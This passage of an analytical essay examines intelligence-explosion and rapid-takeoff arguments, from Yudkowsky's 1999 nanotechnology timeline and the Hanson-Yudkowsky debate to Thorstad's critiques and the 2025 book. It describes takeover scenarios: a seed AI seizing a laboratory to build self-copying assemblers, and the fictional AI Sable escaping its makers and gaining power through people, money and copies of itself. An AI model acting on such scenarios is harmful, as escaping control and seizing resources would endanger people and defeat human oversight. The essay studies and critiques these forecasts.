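Later DNA computers need much less handling. In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at the California Institute of Technology reported a mixture of DNA strands that learned from molecular examples to classify 100-bit patterns, equivalent to images ten dots wide and ten high. That year Qian's group also made DNA circuits that can be reset with heat and reused. Such reactions still take minutes to hours. DNA computers are likely to be used inside test tubes and perhaps living cells, where reacting directly to molecules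 matters more than speed.

### Multiplying the hardware within days

Better components would improve an AI's computer once, while molecular manufacturing could give it as many computers as it needed. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky listed a solution to the protein-folding problem (predicting the shape that a protein's chain of parts will fold into) among the advances that would sharply increase a seed AI's power, because proteins offer a way to build molecular machines. He expected the AI to leap far enough past human ability to create "rapid infrastructure", his term for technologies such as nanotechnology and quantum computing.

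Yudkowsky (1999) sets out his "hoped-for timeline" for a rapid takeoff in the message *The next 100 months*. On 8 January 2008, a seed AI is running on spare time donated from the world's computers. At nine in the morning it breaks through its last bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself. By ten it has taken control of a small basement laboratory and is making an assembler. At eleven the assembler is reproducing throughout the Earth's atmosphere. The timeline leaves "No time to panic" before the Singularity at two in the afternoon.

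Drexler's own figures don't allow this. *Engines of Creation* describes a machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. If it worked without pause, there would be 68 billion copies after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. But doubling starts slowly. An assembler that began work at ten o'clock would have produced about 16,000 copies by two, which together would be smaller than one human cell. Spreading them around the world would be even harder, since even sound takes about 16 hours to reach the other side of the Earth. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would design something much faster than Drexler did, but he would then be relying on abilities that nobody had calculated instead of on Drexler's physics.

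The claim is more reasonable over a period of days. With the doubling time in *Nanosystems*, a kilogram of manufacturing equipment could grow to a million tonnes in three and a half days. The factories would eventually run short of raw materials and energy, but perhaps not soon. If each brain's worth of computing used ten watts, the electricity the world now generates could run about 350 billion brains' worth.

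This would also answer much of the objection about work that fast thinking can't shorten, because building new hardware would take three hours instead of several months. But the result would differ from the one in Yudkowsky's argument about chips. Once a computer's parts are single molecules, they can't shrink much further, so later gains would have to come mainly from building more computers. That resembles Solomonoff's growing population of artificial researchers more than a single mind that doubles in speed without end. Designs would also still need testing, which can take longer than three hours.

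Max More and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford were both sceptical in 1998. More argued that a superintelligence would have to work with slower people and organisations, and that physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". Benford pointed out that anyone who raced ahead of humanity would still need supplies and protection, and that power over physical things would depend on dealing with everyone else. More concedes most of the argument if nanotechnology comes first. But in Yudkowsky's timeline the AI invents it in a morning, starting with only ordinary laboratory equipment, so More's objection applies.

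### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

This scenario depends on whether an assembler can work. The best-known criticism came from Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a molecule of 60 carbon atoms arranged like a football. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible for two reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. The first was that a machine would need a finger to control each of the dozen or so atoms in a chemical reaction, but the fingers are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit in such a tiny space. The second was that an atom that bonds to a finger may not detach in the right place.

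Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and press them together so that they react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes already guide reactions without separate fingers for every atom, and so do ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells according to genetic instructions.

Drexler and Smalley continued their debate in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make many of the materials Drexler wanted, such as silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry an assembler would use without water. Drexler replied that mechanical positioning would bring the molecules together instead of water, and cited his calculations. Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening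 children with stories of self-copying machines.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, so Smalley did not prove that assemblers are impossible. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. Comparing an assembler to an enzyme shows that molecules can guide other molecules, but not that a stiff machine in a vacuum could do the same with the materials that *Nanosystems* requires. Drexler had calculations for some of the reactions but no working tool.

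In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar position. Congress had asked it whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. The committee found that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but could not reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency. It also could not say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments. The forecast of a rapid takeoff depends on the quantities that the committee said people could not reliably predict. An assembler that takes a month to copy itself, or makes too many mistakes to copy itself at all, could be useless for such a takeoff.

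Experiments since then have produced impressive molecules, but no assembler. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* mentions that in 1996 a group at IBM in Zurich slid carbon-60 molecules along a copper surface like the beads of an abacus, and that in 1997 Fraser Stoddart's group described a logic gate made from a molecule with a moving part. Stoddart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jean-Pierre Sauvage and Ben Feringa for molecular machines. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecule with an arm that could build any of four products, depending on the signals they gave it. But chemists had to supply the ingredients and signals, and the molecule could not copy itself.

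Protein folding provides a direct test of one of Yudkowsky's expectations. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted protein shapes so accurately that many biologists considered that part of the problem largely solved. Other researchers now design proteins that don't exist in nature, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a way to begin building molecular machines. This work has helped medicine and biology, but it has not sharply increased anyone's computing power. An AI that solved protein folding would still have needed a long series of experiments to build an assembler.

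So the forecast that a new AI could multiply its hardware within days looks right if somebody builds an assembler with roughly the speed and accuracy that Drexler calculated. But nobody has shown that such an assembler can be built, or that an AI without one could develop it quickly.

### Nanotechnology without a new mind

John Clark, another member of the list, told Hanson that AI was only one path to the singularity. Nanotechnology was a second and quantum computers perhaps a third, and "you only need one path to go somewhere". Bostrom disagreed in his 1998 comment, although he considered nanotechnology and superintelligence the two most important future technologies. He thought it an open question which would arrive first, and believed either would fairly soon lead to the other.

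Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. He also argued that nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. People could then try to grow an intelligence with methods that need a lot of computing power but little understanding, such as artificial neural networks or programs that evolve. His intuition was that this would work within perhaps a few years. If it didn't, they could upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. The singularity would have to wait for somebody to solve the software problem only if uploading also failed.

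But Bostrom thought nanotechnology alone would not be enough for a singularity. He expected progress to be very fast by today's standards, but complicated machines and medical instruments would be so hard to design that several years would presumably pass before nanotechnology made most things. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still count as a singularity. Important parts of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those parts include thoughts and experiences, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

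If the singularity means greater-than-human intelligence, Bostrom is right almost by definition, because a world with better factories but the same minds would not have reached it. If it means runaway growth, his argument is weaker. Complicated new products need new designs, but factories can make more of an existing product without them. If equipment really doubled every three hours, one good design for a solar panel and one for a house could make a lot of people rich very quickly. Growth would slow once people had enough of the things they knew how to make, and after that it would depend on designers again.

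Sandberg doubted that even the first stage would be so easy. He wrote that being able to make powerful devices is not the same as being able to use them efficiently, and that making something useful might also be very hard. He thought it unlikely that any one group would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because competitors and early prototypes would already exist.

People also disagreed about whether faster hardware would lead to greater intelligence. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commenters, imagined that people could model the mind of a small insect and then waited 40 years for a computer with a million times the memory and speed. "All we'll get," he wrote, "is a lot of very fast insects." Yudkowsky was more hopeful about brute force. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second when it beat Kasparov, who examined about two, so it could be called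 a billionth as smart and still won. (The real figure was about 200 million positions a second.) Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a wider search reliably produces better play, but Chislenko was asking about cases where nobody knows what to search for.

Bostrom's guess about neural networks has held up better than Chislenko's joke. Large networks running on very powerful hardware have learned abilities that nobody knew how to program. Bostrom's reasoning about what people could do with enough computing power was sound, but conventional chips provided that power without nanotechnology.

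### The race to get there first

In 1996 Yudkowsky thought AI would easily arrive before nanotechnology. His open letter dismissed *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a society full of nanotechnology, because he expected greater-than-human intelligence long before nanotechnology became so familiar. Three years later he was less sure, and saw nanotechnology mainly as a threat. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race". He therefore wanted to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

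The plan was partly commercial. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Early versions would help programmers find mistakes in their code, and this would be profitable enough to create an industry around the AI. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would pay for the rest. He thought about 100,000 dollars would get the work started, with 300,000 available to keep it going for at least three years.

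An appendix called "Navigation" explains the choice of deadline. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. In 1995 Drexler had told *Wired* magazine to expect nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the middle of the range, then moved the middle to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Although AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, he considered it easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. Uploading was 30 years behind and, in his view, much harder to speed up, so he saw almost no chance of it arriving first.

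These dates were less certain than they appear. In August 1999 a list member called den Otter checked the Ralph Merkle article that Yudkowsky had given as his source for uploading in 2040, and couldn't find the estimate there. Yudkowsky (1999) agreed in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*. The article was about mapping the brain's wiring, which he didn't think would be enough to run a copy of the brain. He could only say that he seemed to remember the date from somewhere, but *The Plan to Singularity* kept it.

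Den Otter also thought it absurd to expect a gap of 25 years between the first assembler and uploading. Yudkowsky explained that the date for uploading assumed that there was no nanotechnology. Once an assembler existed, the clock would start again. He expected almost everything Drexler had ever written about to follow within a year, and gave these times for particular inventions:

| Invention | Time after the first assembler |
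|---|---|
| Self-copying machines designed as weapons | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Defences against self-copying machines that escape by accident ("grey goo") | 1 year |
| A working colony on the Moon | 2 years |
| Uploading | 4 years |
| Uploading at the local supermarket | 6 years |

The order of events explains Yudkowsky's fear better than any single date. He expected weapons to come first, and he thought there would never be a defence against self-copying machines deliberately designed to attack. Den Otter expected people to escape into space before the worst happened, but Yudkowsky doubted that they would get the chance. If Zyvex, an American company trying to build an assembler, succeeded, he thought the US government would probably confiscate the invention, and the result would be a dictatorship or a war.

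In the plan's appendix, Yudkowsky admits that he found it difficult to visualise the "descent into chaos" and could find no explanation of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each one. Even so, his projection of a future in which nobody intervened ended with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world. He argued that these weapons lacked the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons, which made war less likely.

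A section called "If nanotech comes first" lists what Yudkowsky thought people should do if nanotechnology arrived before self-improving AI. The first priority was to keep some part of humanity alive, probably in self-sustaining space stations, and he wanted engineers to design as much of them as possible in advance. He thought the most effective measure was for programmers to write a crude seed AI beforehand that would need far more computing power than existed, and run it as soon as nanotechnology supplied the computers. He expected computers to be among the first things anyone made with nanotechnology, so this would leave the shortest possible time for a war. If the crude AI failed, people might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's nerve cells to create somebody clever enough to finish the work. But devices that work safely inside a brain are much harder to make than weapons, so they would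 probably come too late. He also considered how to preserve knowledge of AI through a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia.

Despite all this, he refused to obstruct nanotechnology. He could only have influenced researchers willing to listen to him, and he thought they were probably the least dangerous people to have the technology. Attacks on them would also invite attacks on AI researchers.

Den Otter's best argument was that a superintelligence is a far more powerful weapon than any self-copying machine, because it can think of new ways to defeat its opponents. Yudkowsky replied that the difference hardly matters to the victims, and that an AI, unlike a nanotechnological weapon, "can have a conscience". He hoped that the AI would go from too stupid to be a threat to too clever to be controlled, with no dangerous stage lasting long enough to matter, but he worried that he was being as naive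 about the misuse of AI as Zyvex was about the military. His answer shows that AI might turn out better than nanotechnology, but den Otter's objection is strongest where Yudkowsky doesn't show how to give an AI a conscience.

"Navigation" also proposes a formula for such decisions, which is to multiply the probability of each possible future by its value, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. Another lowers the chance of war to 20 per cent, but also lowers the chance of the Singularity to 45 per cent. If every other future has a value of zero, the safer action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky said that he had never done the arithmetic, because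 rough magnitudes were usually enough. He added that the method was wrong for any decision where small changes in the estimates would change the advice.

By that standard, the case for hurrying was fragile. It depended on nanotechnology arriving well before AI, but his own range for nanotechnology extended to 2020, the year he gave for AI. In July 2000 supporters founded the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky soon marked much of the plan as obsolete, though mainly because he now thought a small private team could build the AI. Neither technology existed by the deadlines of 2005 and 2010. There was still no assembler by the end of 2020, so nanotechnology missed the range to which he had given a 95 per cent probability. A danger that is decades away, or may never come, gives much less reason to build a seed AI quickly, but den Otter's warning about the AI itself doesn't depend on when nanotechnology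 arrives.

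## The later thesis: returns on intelligence instead of Moore's law

Yudkowsky has called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes the doubling argument, *Singularity Analysis* and the plan for a seed AI. He has also said that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, and that people should forget the word "singularity" because it has gained so many other meanings.

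Yudkowsky kept Good's intelligence explosion and his own 1998 prediction that self-improvement will either stall or run away. Since faster chips no longer drive the process in the later thesis, slow chip factories are a weaker objection to it. But he also dropped the only part of his case that rested on decades of measurements, Moore's law.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their old dispute on the blog Overcoming Bias. The posts are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" refers to an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.

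Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be sudden and local, with a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks or hours. His main reason was that an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. People had gathered knowledge, built tools and found better ways of gaining knowledge, such as science, but they had not improved the brain itself. He also thought that one insight can lead to many others, so a few might make an AI much more capable. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay from about 2012, quotes his conclusion that this kind of self-improvement should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM".

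Hanson expected many people to contribute small improvements, which would spread from firm to firm. He listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if rivals can see one another's work, follow the same standards or need one another's products. He thought information had leaked much more easily in the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions, so no single group had ended up with everything. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work.

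Hanson also expected fast change. In a June 2008 post, he counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the next jump resembled them, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about whether growth would be fast than about whether one project would have most of it.

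Hanson's own growth rates make it harder for him to argue that leaks would keep competitors close together. If rivals take six months to copy the leader's work and abilities double every year, the leader is only about 1.4 times ahead. If abilities double every month, the leader is 64 times ahead, and if they double every week, 67 million times. Hanson could reply that copying would also get faster as the whole economy sped up, but the delay would have to shrink about as quickly as the doubling time for his argument to hold.

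### Engelbart's tools

Hanson's main example began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff have found a set of tools that can improve one another. They plan to keep the improvements to themselves and repeat the process until their costs are so low that they can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

He thought that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed the mouse, email, video conferencing and text with links to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who improve computers, and he had a skilled team. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive,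 even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools need a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights" that usually build up among a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would not.

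Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive", because people's brains still did most of the thinking and better tools didn't improve their brains. *Why AI may not foom* illustrates the limit with a programmer who has to choose a new feature, remember how the code works, compare ways to add the feature, write it, test it and find the mistakes. If looking through the code takes 5 per cent of the time, even a perfect tool for this makes the programmer only about 5 per cent faster. Automating half of the work can at most double a team's speed. A tenfold gain would require automating at least 90 per cent of it, and a hundredfold gain at least 99 per cent.

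This explains Engelbart's failure well, and it also shows how much an AI would have to do for Yudkowsky's argument to hold. A machine that does most of the work of improving itself is still limited by the work it doesn't do. The essay adds that if intelligence depends on many different parts, improving any one of them does little for the whole, so the AI would have to improve nearly all of them. Hanson's explanation also fits what happened. A lack of users may have held Engelbart's team back as much as a lack of recursion did. An AI could supply thousands of small insights itself only if it could find them without watching people use its work.

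### Which past to extrapolate

Hanson defended his method as an "outside view". People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip to the shops. He thought forecasters should likewise start with earlier jumps in growth and distrust new theories about events nobody has seen.

Yudkowsky objected that everyone seemed to choose a different part of the past as a guide to the future. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose the failed predictions of a coming new world. Yudkowsky preferred an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, but when the American central bank tried to use this, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the pattern changed. Yudkowsky thought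 that growth curves produced by unchanging human brains would likewise stop holding once the brains began to improve.

Yudkowsky is right that a curve can fail when its causes change. But this doesn't establish how large the change would be. He could not measure the causes he cited, and he conceded that his model "only made vague qualitative predictions". Hanson had figures, but they described a past that may not apply.

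### Returns on thinking

In 2013, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to build larger, faster or better-designed brains and then reinvesting the gains. He thought better design would help most and extra copies of the same mind least.

He introduced the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, and k was the average number of new neutrons each one led to. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, or fourteen times before Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings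 would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The uranium example separates the question of whether each gain leads to more than one further gain from the question of how long each round takes. The old argument about chips treated these as one question. Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium. He described three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value of k | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each further gain in ability takes a multiple of the work of the last | Even millions of copies of a great mathematician achieve little more than one |
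| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | AI adds to the growth of the whole economy, as earlier technologies did | Growth speeds up greatly, but no single AI contributes more than a small part |
| Explosion | Well above 1, with short rounds | An AI can reinvest in its own design, which people never could | One AI quickly outgrows everyone else |

He attributed the middle view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.

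Yudkowsky no longer cared much about new chips because rounds of self-improvement could be short. He wrote that an investment that grows 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that grows by a factor of 1.001 in an hour, which would grow about 6,300-fold over the year. But the comparison assumes that the AI can find 8,760 such gains in a row, which his critics doubt.

Yudkowsky still gave the old calculation, with its total of 36 months, but only as a simple illustration of feedback. He doubted that the scenario mattered in practice, observing that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He called it "entirely pointless" to predict when AI would arrive by graphing Moore's law, because better programs keep changing what a given computer can do. More hardware could still set off an intelligence explosion, though, because it makes each improvement to a program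 more valuable. If a design had k just below 1, running it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware might raise k above 1. He saw no way to estimate how likely this was.

### Evidence from brains

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that k could be large. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people can do far more than four times as much. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't always need exponentially more hardware.

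He also argued from the brain's energy use that better mental design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile as our ancestors evolved, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on slightly less, and more thinking were of little further use, natural selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew.

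He also argued that evolution had not slowed down, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Fossil dates support this: the earlier transition took a little over two million years and the later one about one and a half million. Natural selection produced these changes through random mutations, without any understanding of brains. He reasoned that if its steady pressure could keep producing smarter brains, a mind that improved the process of improvement itself should accelerate.

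This is good evidence that useful improvements existed between an ape's brain and ours, but weaker evidence about improvements above the human level. Yudkowsky noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and that selection has not strongly favored larger brains very recently. The returns may have fallen, at least as measured by the number of surviving children. *Why AI may not foom* adds that evolution could change the number and density of neurons and the connections between them, while an AI confined to its existing computers can change only its software. Brains also never had to find their own improvements, because natural selection produced them.

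Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations. The forum essay argues that hunter-gatherers, who lack a modern education, can't design toys a thousand times as good as a chimpanzee's. A species can invent language only once. Yudkowsky replied that humans are probably only just past this threshold, because they can't copy whole skills from one brain to another as AIs could. He found it hard to believe that humans had already passed every such threshold. His view is reasonable, but he admitted that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute it.

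### What would count against it

Yudkowsky wanted each side to state which observations would prove it wrong. A fossil record in which every improvement took ten times as long as the last would have counted against his view. An AI that improved itself slowly and steadily without help would also have counted against it, because he still predicted either a stall or a breakthrough.

His prediction was broad, however. He allowed for a narrow range of minds that would progress slowly, but didn't say how narrow. Once self-improvement became self-sustaining, reaching superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years. An AI that needed centuries would not refute him either, because a faster project would overtake it.

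Yudkowsky's model suggests sharper tests. If AIs did nearly all AI research for several generations, and each generation gained less than the one before despite having as much hardware and time, k would be below 1. If competing projects stayed close throughout a rapid takeoff, he would be right that takeoff is fast but wrong that it produces a single winner.

### Do better designers make proportionally better designs?

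Any such loop needs what Chalmers's 2010 paper calls the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings an equal percentage gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. If each machine can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence doubles in seven or eight generations and grows a thousandfold in about 72.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this. He replied that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs and a larger gain in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

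The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence and rejects only the argument for the growth supposed to follow. He points out that Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so this one example can't show that gains will stay proportional through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers infers skill at design from intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

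Both objections show that "always" is too strong. A small departure from proportionality is enough to change the result. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than the original, and each later percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before. Intelligence then never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level.

Thorstad finds a related weakness in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast an AI improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of doing so, which he calls recalcitrance. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Moravec's 1999 equation gives the same times for computer speed when the doubling time is 18 months. So Bostrom was still using the recursive Moore's law that Yudkowsky had abandoned.

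The example requires improvement to become easier as the AI becomes more intelligent. To support this, Bostrom asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months. Thorstad (2022), in the working paper of the same title, replies that the effort was far from constant and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. He is right on both points, and the rise in chip research alone shows that effort was not constant.

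### Will the improvements run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would be harder to make no matter who was looking for them.

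Thorstad also cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research. But that fall was small compared with the improvement in chips, and on the main estimate it is too small to prevent a runaway if machines get faster along with their hardware. He shows that ideas get harder to find, but he doesn't compare how much harder they get with how much better the researchers become, and nobody has either figure for intelligence itself.

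*Why AI may not foom* does calculate how fast an AI might improve itself. In its example, an AI matches all the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of work. It then adds one year's worth of research every year, an improvement of little more than 1 per cent, and would need over fifty years to double its quality. This assumes that quality rises in a straight line with years of research and that the AI stays on the same hardware. But according to the essay, four times the hardware would make the AI four times as smart, so its owners could improve it faster by buying more computers.

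Thorstad next objects that AI progress faces bottlenecks, such as the mines, power stations and factories needed for better hardware. These rule out endless acceleration, but if machines could speed up nine-tenths of AI research without limit, nearly a decade of research at the current pace would still fit into a year. The same reply applies to the physical limits he cites. Transistors only ten times as wide as an atom can't shrink much further, but we can infer little from this about how much the programs that run on them could improve.

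Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that its advocates must supply extraordinary evidence before the claim deserves much credence. Yudkowsky had written that every argument for an explosion becomes an argument against one when negated, and that other forecasts would look no more plausible if examined in equal depth. Thorstad has the stronger argument when the claim is that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude. But a forecast that machines will stop near the human level also needs evidence, and he doesn't defend such a forecast.

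### Chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question whether more computing power leads to an intelligence explosion. He showed on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. A 100-point lead in Elo rating means an expected score of 64 per cent.

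Felten asked what would follow if machine design worked like chess. With I for intelligence and a constant a, his assumption is

dI/dt = a × log I.

Each doubling of intelligence then adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. A machine at level 1,024 improves ten times as fast as a machine at level 2, although it is 512 times as intelligent. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T × log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" but said that nobody can know for sure.

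Thorstad extends the point to Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, where studies found exponential growth in computing power but at best linear gains in performance. He also observes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The shape of these curves depends partly on the units. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Other measures, such as the accuracy of a weather forecast, have a ceiling, so they can't grow exponentially for long.

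Extra speed is also more useful in research than in chess. A chess program on a computer twice as fast can either search further in the same time and play slightly better, or play exactly as well as before in half the time. Finishing sooner is of little use to a chess player, but a researcher who does the same work in half the time doubles the pace of discovery. Felten's curve therefore casts little doubt on Yudkowsky's original argument, in which researchers only have to think faster, but it is a more serious problem for the later thesis, which depends on their thinking better.

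Yudkowsky had already used chess as an example in 2013. He too noted that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only linear gains in rating, but he added that programs had improved much faster than hardware. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop computer, a gap that would make it about an 18-to-1 favourite. He claimed that in any visibly improving field of computing, modern programs on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old programs on a modern one.

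Compilers are a counterexample. According to *Why AI may not foom*, three decades of compiler research up to 2001 made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster, far less than better chips did. The returns on better software vary by field, so we can't tell from chess or compilers how much an AI would gain by improving itself.

### An advantage without an explosion

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a more cautious case in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), written for the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found. They explicitly did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that faster computers would mean faster thought or that progress in AI would accelerate. Instead they listed advantages a machine would have over a person of similar ability. It could run on more hardware, think faster, copy itself, edit its own code and coordinate with copies that had the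 same goals. If computers were already plentiful when the first such program appeared, its owners could run many copies at once.

Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that these advantages don't answer his point that ideas get harder to find. They would increase the effort machines put into research, but his point is about how much each unit of effort yields. This is a good reply to the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, the standard he takes from Chalmers. But he allows that harder ideas may not greatly threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A million copies of a capable researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, could outdo every human laboratory even if they never made a better version of themselves. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list is a stronger argument for that kind of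 superiority than for an explosion.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding the result or being able to choose its goals. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would pursue goals its makers never intended and use the Earth's resources to achieve them, and humanity would die as a side effect.

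They describe how an AI that can do AI research might make rapid progress, and how much faster transistors switch than nerve cells fire, but they give no schedule. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

The book's central story also has no early explosion of self-improvement. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and gains power by using people, money and copies of itself. It holds off on building a more intelligent successor because it doesn't yet know how to make one that shares its goals, and it becomes superintelligent only late in the story. There is a sudden jump near the beginning, but it comes from a new way of running the AI on a huge number of chips.

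The conclusion requires machines to become much more capable than people eventually, but not quickly. It would fail if intelligence levelled off near the human level. Speed matters more to a supporting argument, that people will get only one attempt. If ability rises slowly, researchers can study many AIs that are almost dangerous before they face one that is. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there will still be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on it. That could happen at any speed, but a smaller step between the systems leaves fewer untested differences, so they need either a large jump or a reason why small differences would be fatal.

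### From haste to halting

In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and in 1999 he hoped to finish a seed AI within a few years. He thought a mind far wiser than ours would work out what was truly worth doing. In the early 2000s he came to believe that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. A machine could be extremely good at achieving whatever goal it had, and almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire matter and energy. By 2008 he was writing that his earlier plans could have destroyed the world.

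Yudkowsky's view of how an AI's intelligence would grow changed much less than his view of what goals it would have. An intelligence explosion is a reason to hurry if superintelligence is good by nature, but it leaves little time to correct a mistake if the AI's goals depend on what its makers manage to build into it. In 1999 he reassured den Otter that an AI could have a conscience, but his later work centred on how difficult it is to give it one.

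In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he still called large returns on intelligence neither good news nor bad. He thought they would make the outcome depend more on what people decided beforehand, and he hoped researchers would solve the problem of goals in time. By March 2023 he had lost that hope, and he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

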